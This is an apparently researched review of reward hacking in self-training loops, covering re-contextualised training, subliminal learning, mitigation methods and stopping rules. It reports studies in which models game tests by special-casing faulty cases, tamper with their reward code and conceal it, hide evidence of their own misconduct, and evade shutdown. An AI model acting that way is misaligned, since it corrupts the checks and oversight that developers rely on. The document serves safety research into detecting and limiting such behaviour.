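Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* whether changing the prompt can strengthen a behaviour that the filter has removed from the final answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems that each included one incorrect test case. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and its incorrect test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case. The researchers counted any program that did this as a hack, short for *reward hacking*, the usual name for using an exploit.

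To produce the training data, the researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the incorrect ones, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. They added this to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. With this instruction, 28% of the model's programs were hacks.

They drew ten solutions per problem, had a language model mark the hacks, and kept one of the honest solutions at random. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed. The final training set had only 146 solutions.

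Standard training kept the instruction in the prompt. What the researchers call re-contextualised training removed it, so the model learned to give the same honest programs in response to an innocuous prompt. For comparison, they trained on hacks only. They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

| Programs in the training set | Instruction during training | Hacking on new problems |
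|---|---|---|
| All honest | Kept | Fell |
| All honest | Removed | Rose significantly |
| All hacks | Kept | Slightly more than in the row above |
| All hacks | Removed | Rose most |

Comparing the first two rows is the most informative, because only the prompt differs. The third row is a weaker benchmark because, as one reader objected, training on hacks with the instruction in place partly teaches the model to follow the instruction, so it may not make the model hack much when the instruction is absent.

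An ordinary self-training loop samples and trains with the same prompt, so it resembles the first row, where the filter worked as intended. The second row applies to pipelines that change the prompt between sampling and training. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack. They trained for a single round in one coding environment and a multiple-choice version of it, so it is not known whether the effect grows when the procedure repeats.

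### Reasoning text or something subtler?

The model wrote out its reasoning before each program, and the filter judged only whether the program was a hack. In the honest training set, the model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. On the smallest-number problem, it considered in its reasoning adding a special case for the faulty test, and then wrote the correct program. Azarbal and colleagues think that training on such text made the model reason about the tests more often, and that it sometimes acted on this reasoning once no filter was removing the results. They called seven of ten randomly drawn examples of the text innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

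They also considered a subtler explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which a model can apparently pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with it. This effect should mostly disappear when the model that learns has a different base from the model that wrote the text, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Removing the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o. Hacking fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, but every model still hacked more after re-contextualised training than after standard training.

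The effect is therefore not purely subliminal if subliminal learning needs a shared base model. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there. The two explanations also overlap, because a trait can be transmitted subliminally even in text that mentions related subjects.

Readers of the post proposed other explanations. One suggested that the filter selected for talk about hacking. If filtering removes the problems that models naturally hack, the closest a model can come to hacking on the remaining problems is to mention the tests without acting on the thought. He gave an 80% chance that the cross-model effect would fall by at least half if every problem contributed one honest solution. Azarbal replied that the experiment already worked that way, except for problems on which all ten attempts were hacks, so this explanation can't account for much of the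 effect. Another reader suspected that hacks had slipped past the judge, but the set was small enough to inspect by hand. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked one of two programs.

The most direct test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. Several readers expected this to remove most of the increase, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. She predicted that halving the number of reasoning texts that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. Nobody in the discussion reported results from either experiment.

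Turner regards the experiment as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader replied that the experiment shows only that training makes the written reasoning more likely. Training favours whatever change most easily produces the same text, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced it.

Later work on *inoculation prompting*, which Azarbal and Gillioz helped develop, changes the prompt in the opposite direction. Developers request the exploit in the training prompt and remove the request when the model is in use. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that this nearly eliminated hacking in use, though the model's ability to solve the task suffered early in training and only partly recovered. The two results are consistent if a model mainly learns what its prompt doesn't already explain. It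 could then produce a requested hack without becoming more inclined to hack in general, but would have to acquire a concern about tests to produce reasoning full of that concern after an innocuous prompt.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines their procedure. A *teacher* model gets a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the continuations made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a *student* model on them without the prompt. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal. In some cases it says "cat" much more often than before, although cats never appear in its training data.

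A short calculation suggests why a shared starting model matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small and includes the trait. Their outputs for any input then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Each step therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it level, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation is only suggestive for sampled text and for traits that come from a prompt, which changes a model's outputs but not its weights.

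In a self-training loop, the model that generates the data and the model that learns from them always descend from the same original model. If developers keep training the current generator with the same prompt, Δ (the difference between the generator and the learner) is zero, and no traits need to be transmitted because the learner already has them. If they restart from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, Δ contains everything that earlier rounds changed. The accepted answers might then pass on traits that the restart seemed to remove, and inspecting the answers wouldn't reveal them.

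The evidence that this happens in practice is weak so far. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when they fine-tune all of the student's weights. It appears with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and depends on their *rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which they can change each weight matrix. When the trait was a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

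The prompt matters just as much. The 50.4% came from a model trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt. Testing without a system prompt lowered the figure to 12.9%. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect in the cases tested. The effect also occurred in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

Full fine-tuning therefore seems to protect a loop from this channel, but projects that train LoRA adapters, such as Chaudhry's, could be exposed at some ranks. Calling the effect an artifact may still be too dismissive, because Cloud and colleagues found strong, reliable transmission in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. These experiments involve one teacher and one round of training, so any build-up over a chain of generators is an inference.

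### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

A verifier that rewards an exploit on one task does not specify how the model should behave on others. The earliest evidence that exploits carry over to other tasks comes from models that are now several generations old.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes expert iteration with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of tasks that reward misbehaviour. In one, a user states an opinion and asks whether the model shares it, and the model scores by agreeing. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers drew five answers per prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from every training set.

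The researchers measured exploitation on four held-out sets of tasks throughout training. In one, the model chose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a list of special cases that passed all the tests. In another, it handled someone's email and could avoid consequences by marking a message about its own misconduct as safe to ignore. On average, the model exploited these tasks 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 on the choice of programs.

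An unscored trait also changed in this experiment. The model reasoned in a scratchpad that the evaluator never saw, and after training this reasoning referred more often to the user's beliefs and to how the answer would be evaluated. Such reasoning helps the model earn rewards on many exploitable tasks, so selection could favour it across all four training sets, and the model could then use it on new tasks.

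Few other studies have tracked exploitation of held-out tasks over many rounds of self-training. This study's conditions favoured exploitation, however, because every training prompt rewarded misbehaviour and all the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions. Training on imitation data that mixed exploitable and sound tasks produced smaller increases, of 1.3 to 2 times.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a sequence of increasingly serious exploits. The model first learned to echo a user's political views, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward, which they had never done in training. It tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and concealed the change in seven. A model that had not gone through the sequence never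 tampered in 100,000 trials.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the rate of tampering is tiny, even though the researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private scratchpad. Later training against sycophancy made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) used a similar sequence of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and reports that standard expert iteration never led the model to overwrite its reward. Two of three runs stalled at an earlier task. When the model could make several attempts within one context and reflect on them, and was then trained on the successful ones, it overwrote the reward in very rare cases. How candidates are generated can thus affect which exploits spread, even when the tasks are the same.

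### Which models generalise this way?

More recent experiments have found much larger effects, mostly by training directly on examples of exploits. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes training GPT-4.1 on low-quality answers that overfit a stated metric. The dataset had 1,073 short dialogues on 35 kinds of low-stakes task, filtered by a GPT-4o judge to remove harmful or dishonest content. Even with this filtering, GPT-4.1 learned to exploit unfamiliar metrics and also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as evading shutdown.

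*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on exploits that cause minor harm raised the rate of successful exploitation on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the model didn't have to generalise very far.

Open models with a similar ability to find coding exploits can differ widely in their inclination to use them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained several open models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

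Khalifa and colleagues tested a pipeline closer to ordinary practice. A model receives some numbers, a target, and two program files, and must combine the numbers to reach the target. It can also cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were false accepts where o4-mini had cheated. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered set and then applied reinforcement learning with the same faulty test.

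Before this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had led only two of eight models to cheat. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the models on HumanEval, where cheating took other forms, such as copying expected values from the visible tests into the program. A language model identified these cases, in moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers.

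| Model | Training on exploits | Exploitation on other tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Fine-tuning | About 25% of cases | EleutherAI |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuning | Below 5% of cases | EleutherAI |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | From 3% to 38% of passing programs | Khalifa and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | From 4% to 41% of passing programs | Khalifa and colleagues |
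| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 3% after fine-tuning, 17% after reinforcement learning | Khalifa and colleagues |

The two studies' results for Qwen 3 are compatible. In both, fine-tuning on exploits produced little spontaneous exploitation elsewhere, and exploitation increased when reinforcement learning rewarded the exploit. EleutherAI had also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models without first showing them examples, and the models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all.

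A model family's resistance to cheating may also depend on the share of exploits in its training data. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of cases after training on the set with 1.2% exploits. When it trained on a smaller set of 2,000 examples with 5% to 20% exploits, it eventually cheated in about 80% of cases. A low cheating rate after training on one contaminated dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model family is safe.

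These more recent experiments mostly fine-tuned models on a fixed set of examples. Khalifa and colleagues added many steps of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but did not use the resulting model to generate data for another filtered round. Any estimate of how quickly a general tendency to exploit verifiers would grow in a repeated loop is therefore still an inference from the odds rule and the older GPT-3.5 result.

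In this setting, the inclination to cheat depended on visible examples of cheating. When every cheating solution was removed before fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning was repeated, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other condition tested.

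## How can accumulated selection be measured and limited?

A system with an imperfect verifier may be safer if it searches less hard for outputs that the verifier scores highly. Taylor et al. (2016) call this *mild optimization*, which means doing a task well enough without optimizing more than necessary. Their examples include chess programs that search fewer moves ahead so people can enjoy playing against them, and early stopping, where developers end training before a model fits its data too closely.

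Telling a system to accept the first plan that is good enough doesn't reliably achieve this. In Taylor et al.'s example, a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks an action at random from, say, the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives her main result that a quantilizer using the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of acting on the base distribution, and one using the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The first bound holds because discarding nine tenths of the probability and scaling up the rest can't make any action more than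 ten times as likely as it was.

A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports limiting an agent's capabilities. If they are limited enough, some imperfect version of the true goal would lead to better results than today's, however little the developer tells the agent about that goal. But a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the developer has specified the goal in astronomical detail. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular verifier is good enough or how tight the limits must be.

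### Why counting search steps isn't enough

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so the guarantee is only as good as that distribution. Taylor et al. consider this the main difficulty, because a random action from the distribution must be safe and one from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests sampling from a trained generative model as the natural way to build a quantilizer. In a self-training loop, that model changes every round, and the base distribution changes with it.

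Suppose each round trains the generator to reproduce exactly the top 10% of its previous outputs. After three rounds, it produces the top 0.1% of the original model's outputs, and the limit on harm has risen from 10 to 1,000 times the original level. If an exploit has the highest score and makes up 0.05% of the original outputs, quantilizing the original model once would raise its share to 0.5%. After three rounds, the exploit makes up half of all outputs, even when the developers sample only one answer. Quantilizing this generator once more would make every output an exploit.

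Limiting search at the time of use restricts what search adds, but it does not remove what the generator learned from earlier searches, as KataGo's play without search shows.

A commenter on the forum post suggested using this drift deliberately, by feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for "pretty good" biology research gradually rises. The commenter wasn't sure that this would be safer than asking for superhuman research directly. The post's author found it only slightly reassuring, because a gradual path could also lead from an ordinary human's level to a dangerous model.

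### A training record

Taylor et al. wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. For a self-training loop, developers can get much of the answer by recording the loop's history during training. The record should include the number of candidates drawn and accepted in each round, the verifier's version, and the model and prompt behind each training example. It should also include how far each new generator diverges from its predecessor and from the original model. Hidden tests, which are not used in training, help show whether the accepted outputs are good.

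The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The run uses 1,000 programming problems and eight candidate solutions per problem. The original model, M0, solves 26% of new problems. Every round of training starts from M0's weights and uses all the examples kept so far. After round two, the developers find a gap in their test suite, V1, and replace it with V2.

| Entry | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
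|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the candidates | M0 | M1 | M2 |
| Prompt in sampling and training | Same | Same | Same |
| Candidates drawn | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Verifier | V1 | V1 | V2 |
| Candidates accepted | 2,400 (30%) | 3,600 (45%) | 3,200 (40%) |
| New examples kept | 900 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Failures on hidden tests among 200 of the new examples | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Training set, by writer | 900 M0 | 900 M0, 1,100 M1 | 900 M0, 1,100 M1, 1,000 M2 |
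| Model produced | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| KL from the previous model, in nats | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| KL from M0, in nats | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| New problems solved | 33% | 36% | 39% |

M3 trained on 3,000 examples, of which 2,000 had passed only the faulty verifier V1. Models after M0 wrote 2,100 of the 3,000, although training always started from M0. A user who asks M3 for one answer would see none of this.

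### How each entry can mislead

The number of candidates is a poor measure of selection without the acceptance rate, because a yes-or-no filter applies no selection if every candidate passes. The acceptance rate can also mislead, because it depends on how strict the verifier is as well as how good the generator is. In round three it fell from 45% to 40% because V2 was stricter, even though the generator kept improving.

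A verifier's version number doesn't change when the generator learns a new way to get incorrect outputs accepted. V1 was the same in the first two rounds, but the share of kept examples that failed the hidden tests rose from 4% in the first round to 9% in the second.

Recording which model wrote an example may not show how the prompt affected it. If the developers had told M0 to pass the tests at any cost and then deleted that instruction before training, as in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, a record without prompts would look the same as if they had never given the instruction. The label "original model" can also mislead, because M0 may itself come from an earlier loop or have been trained on another model's filtered answers. M0's divergence is zero by definition, so it doesn't measure any of that earlier selection.

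KL divergence from the previous model misses most of the accumulated change when many small steps go in the same direction, as with repeated best-of-4. KL divergence from the original model includes those steps but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful exploit appears in one in a million of the original model's outputs and one in a hundred of the trained model's, and nothing else changes. The exploit is now 10,000 times as common, yet the divergence is only 0.08 nats. A harmless change, such as writing "Answer:" before the result 99% of the time instead of 10%, produces a divergence of 2.2 nats.

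A limit on divergence caps how common any one behaviour can become. With a limit of 0.08 nats, this exploit couldn't exceed 1% of outputs. But developers can't calculate this cap without knowing how often the original model showed the behaviour, and they rarely know that about an exploit they haven't discovered.

### Restarting from the original model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared different starting points for each round of training from simulated human feedback. In each of four rounds, the latest generator, with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model, standing in for human raters, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model, which served as the verifier, on these choices and then trained the generator to score highly on it. They used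 the larger model's scores as the true reward.

Restarting from the original generator gave the most robust results, which improved with each round. When training continued from the latest generator, it exploited the reward model's errors and couldn't recover. Its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging the old and new weights produced steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting also limits how much a generator can gain from continued optimization.

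These results apply only partly to loops that imitate accepted answers. Wolf and colleagues reused comparisons, in which a bad answer can appear as the one to avoid. STaR and similar methods use accepted answers as examples to copy, so a restarted generator can relearn the same exploit from the data. In the invented run, judging by the hidden tests, about 135 of M2's 2,000 training examples were faulty, and restarting from M0 did not remove them.

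### Rechecking old data

Once the developers have V2, they can run it on those 2,000 examples. Suppose it rejects 110 of the faulty ones. Deleting these and retraining from M0 removes most of the known mistakes, but the training data still contains about 25 faulty examples that V2 also misses. It also still contains the 1,000 examples that M2 wrote after learning from the faulty data. These passed V2, but they may share habits that no test checks.

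Rechecking can also recover good solutions that the old verifier wrongly rejected, but only if the developers saved them. V1 rejected 10,000 candidates in the first two rounds. Some problems may also need new attempts. In a loop like DeepSeek's, which stops working on a problem once it has an accepted proof, developers who delete a false proof must also return the theorem to the list of problems to attempt.

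For a complete repair, the developers would apply V2 to the first round's candidates, train a new M1 and repeat everything after that. They would replace the 16,000 candidates from rounds two and three and run two more rounds of generation and training. Rechecking the stored data takes much less compute because it needs only the verifier and one new training run. It makes sense as a first step, followed by a complete rerun if the faults were common or serious enough.

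### Updating the verifier between rounds

A new verifier trained in each round can learn from outputs that the previous one scored too highly. Wolf and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small gap remained after four. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the generator had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. With updated reward models and restarts, the true reward stayed positive at similar distances.

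Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of old and new models gave no clear advantage over using the latest model alone. Averaging scores helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

Each four-round run took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the larger model took another 18 hours. Projects with human raters would also have to pay for new comparisons in every round. The experiment used small models and simulated raters, so it doesn't show how many rounds would be worthwhile with human raters.

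*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines an updated verifier with restarts and rechecking for mathematics and programming. The verifier scores every step of a solution, and the largest drop between steps marks the likely first error. The current generator then continues the solution from just before and just after the suspect step. A starting point counts as correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the known answer. *SAPO* then retrains the verifier on the corrected labels, uses it to rescore solutions from all rounds, and trains the original model to prefer high-scoring solutions to low-scoring ones.

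The table compares the GSM8K accuracy of SAPO, repeated rejection sampling and GRPO after a first stage of training on human-written solutions.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO, round 1 | 37.0% | 29.4% | 46.1% |
| SAPO, round 2 | 38.1% | 32.6% | 48.1% |
| SAPO, round 3 | 41.6% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| Repeated rejection sampling | 40.8% | 29.0% | 48.7% |
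| GRPO | 46.2% | 26.5% | 44.7% |

All three models improved in every round, although GRPO worked better for Qwen. Updating the verifier explains only part of SAPO's result. Removing the verifier and judging solutions by their final answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 0.9 points and Llama's by 1.4. Chen and colleagues didn't separately test restarting or rechecking.

They also tested whether an old verifier still works with a newer generator. On a fixed set of GSM8K solutions, the third-round generator's checks contradicted 58.7% of the first-round verifier's labels for Qwen, 61.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Gemma. With the third-round verifier, the rates were 54.6%, 54.5% and 51.4%. The first-round verifier had done almost as badly with the first-round generator, at 58.6%, 60.3% and 54.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training a better verifier, and pairing an old verifier with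 a newer generator seems to have been a small problem over three rounds.

These percentages measure agreement between two related models, because each verifier starts with the generator's weights. The labels are based on known answers, but a flawed step still counts as correct if a later continuation reaches the answer by luck. Checking only the suspect step, rather than every step, reduces the labelling work by a factor of two to three.

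A model often misses the error in a plausible solution but can find it when it also sees a correct one. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier to reproduce the feedback a model gives with a reference solution, without seeing the reference itself. The generator then used the verifier's feedback to revise its answers. With an untrained verifier, scores kept rising from one revision to the next while accuracy stalled. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were correct three to five times as often.

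The generator then trained for one round with feedback from this verifier, which stayed fixed. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. First-attempt accuracy, measured without the verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that the base model, Qwen3-8B, had solved at least once but in fewer than 20% of attempts, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. Further standard reinforcement learning brought no gain.

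Much of the improvement didn't depend on the better verifier. Across both problem sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator gave itself feedback without special training, and to 31.2% when the trained verifier gave the feedback. The difference was larger after 20 revisions, with 39.4% accuracy using the generator's own feedback and 43.3% using the verifier's. The design protects the generator because bad feedback can waste an attempt but can't lead to a reward for a wrong answer. However, training the verifier requires reference solutions, and the results don't show what happens when both models keep training each other over many rounds.

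All these methods use information from outside the loop, whether from a separate judge, known answers or reference solutions. Updating a verifier using only the generator's own outputs is much riskier, as the collapses under majority vote showed.

### Checks the loop never trains on

A separate check can reveal a fault in the verifier only if the check does not share that fault. Hidden tests written by the author of the original test suite may omit the same cases, so having a person read some of the programs can help more than adding another hundred tests. The sample also has to be large enough to include rare exploits. If an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a reader who would recognise it has a 63% chance of finding it in a random sample of 100 and a 95% chance in a sample of 300.

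Developers can make a check's scores misleading by using them to choose a model, even if the generator never trains on the check. Suppose they test ten models that each have a true accuracy of 50%, giving each its own random set of 200 problems, and keep the one with the highest score. That model will score about 55% on average, purely by luck. To get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, they have to test it on problems they didn't use to choose it. Likewise, if they add hidden tests to the verifier, they need new hidden tests for the next round. The audits that Rajput and colleagues simulated fed the discovered mistakes back into training, so those items couldn't serve as a separate check afterwards.

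### When to stop

Early stopping relies on the true reward improving before it gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as the usual pattern when a model trains against a fixed reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that whether it happens depends on which outputs the verifier scores wrongly. Its example has five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 at the start. One faulty scoring rule overrates outputs that are rare at first, and optimization raises the true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. Another overrates an output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start and it would be best not to optimize at all. Developers can't tell from the score alone which case they are in.

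Developers can learn more from a rule based on hidden tests. In the invented run, they might decide to stop if more than 5% of the 200 audited examples fail. The run would pass in round one, with 4%, and stop in round two, with 9%, before M2 had trained on the faulty data. M1 would still retain whatever it had learned from the first round's faulty examples. Even if the true failure rate were 4% in every round, chance variation in the audited sample would trigger the rule in nearly one round in five.

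Stopping permanently would leave the developers with M1, which solves 33% of new problems, instead of M3, which solves 39%. Pausing to repair the verifier would sacrifice less capability if they could then continue safely. Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run involved a similar trade-off, since even its peak performance was well below that achieved by training with a real answer key.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, stopping after the first round would have left final GSM8K scores 4.6 points lower for Qwen, 4.8 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. On MATH, which wasn't part of the training data, Qwen gained only 1.7 points in later rounds, and the other two models hardly changed. A developer who cares mainly about general mathematical ability therefore gives up less by stopping early than the GSM8K scores suggest.

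Staying close to the original model has a similar drawback. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over a base model, equal to the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. Training to raise this bound prevents reward hacking, but in some cases the bound can't rise above zero even though a better model exists. This can happen when the improvement requires an action the base model never takes.

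The best stopping point can also differ between problems. When Wu and Raghunathan let their trained generator revise its answers repeatedly, the chance that at least one of many attempts was right peaked and then declined. The peak often came later on harder problems, so a limit based on easier problems would stop work on the harder ones too soon.
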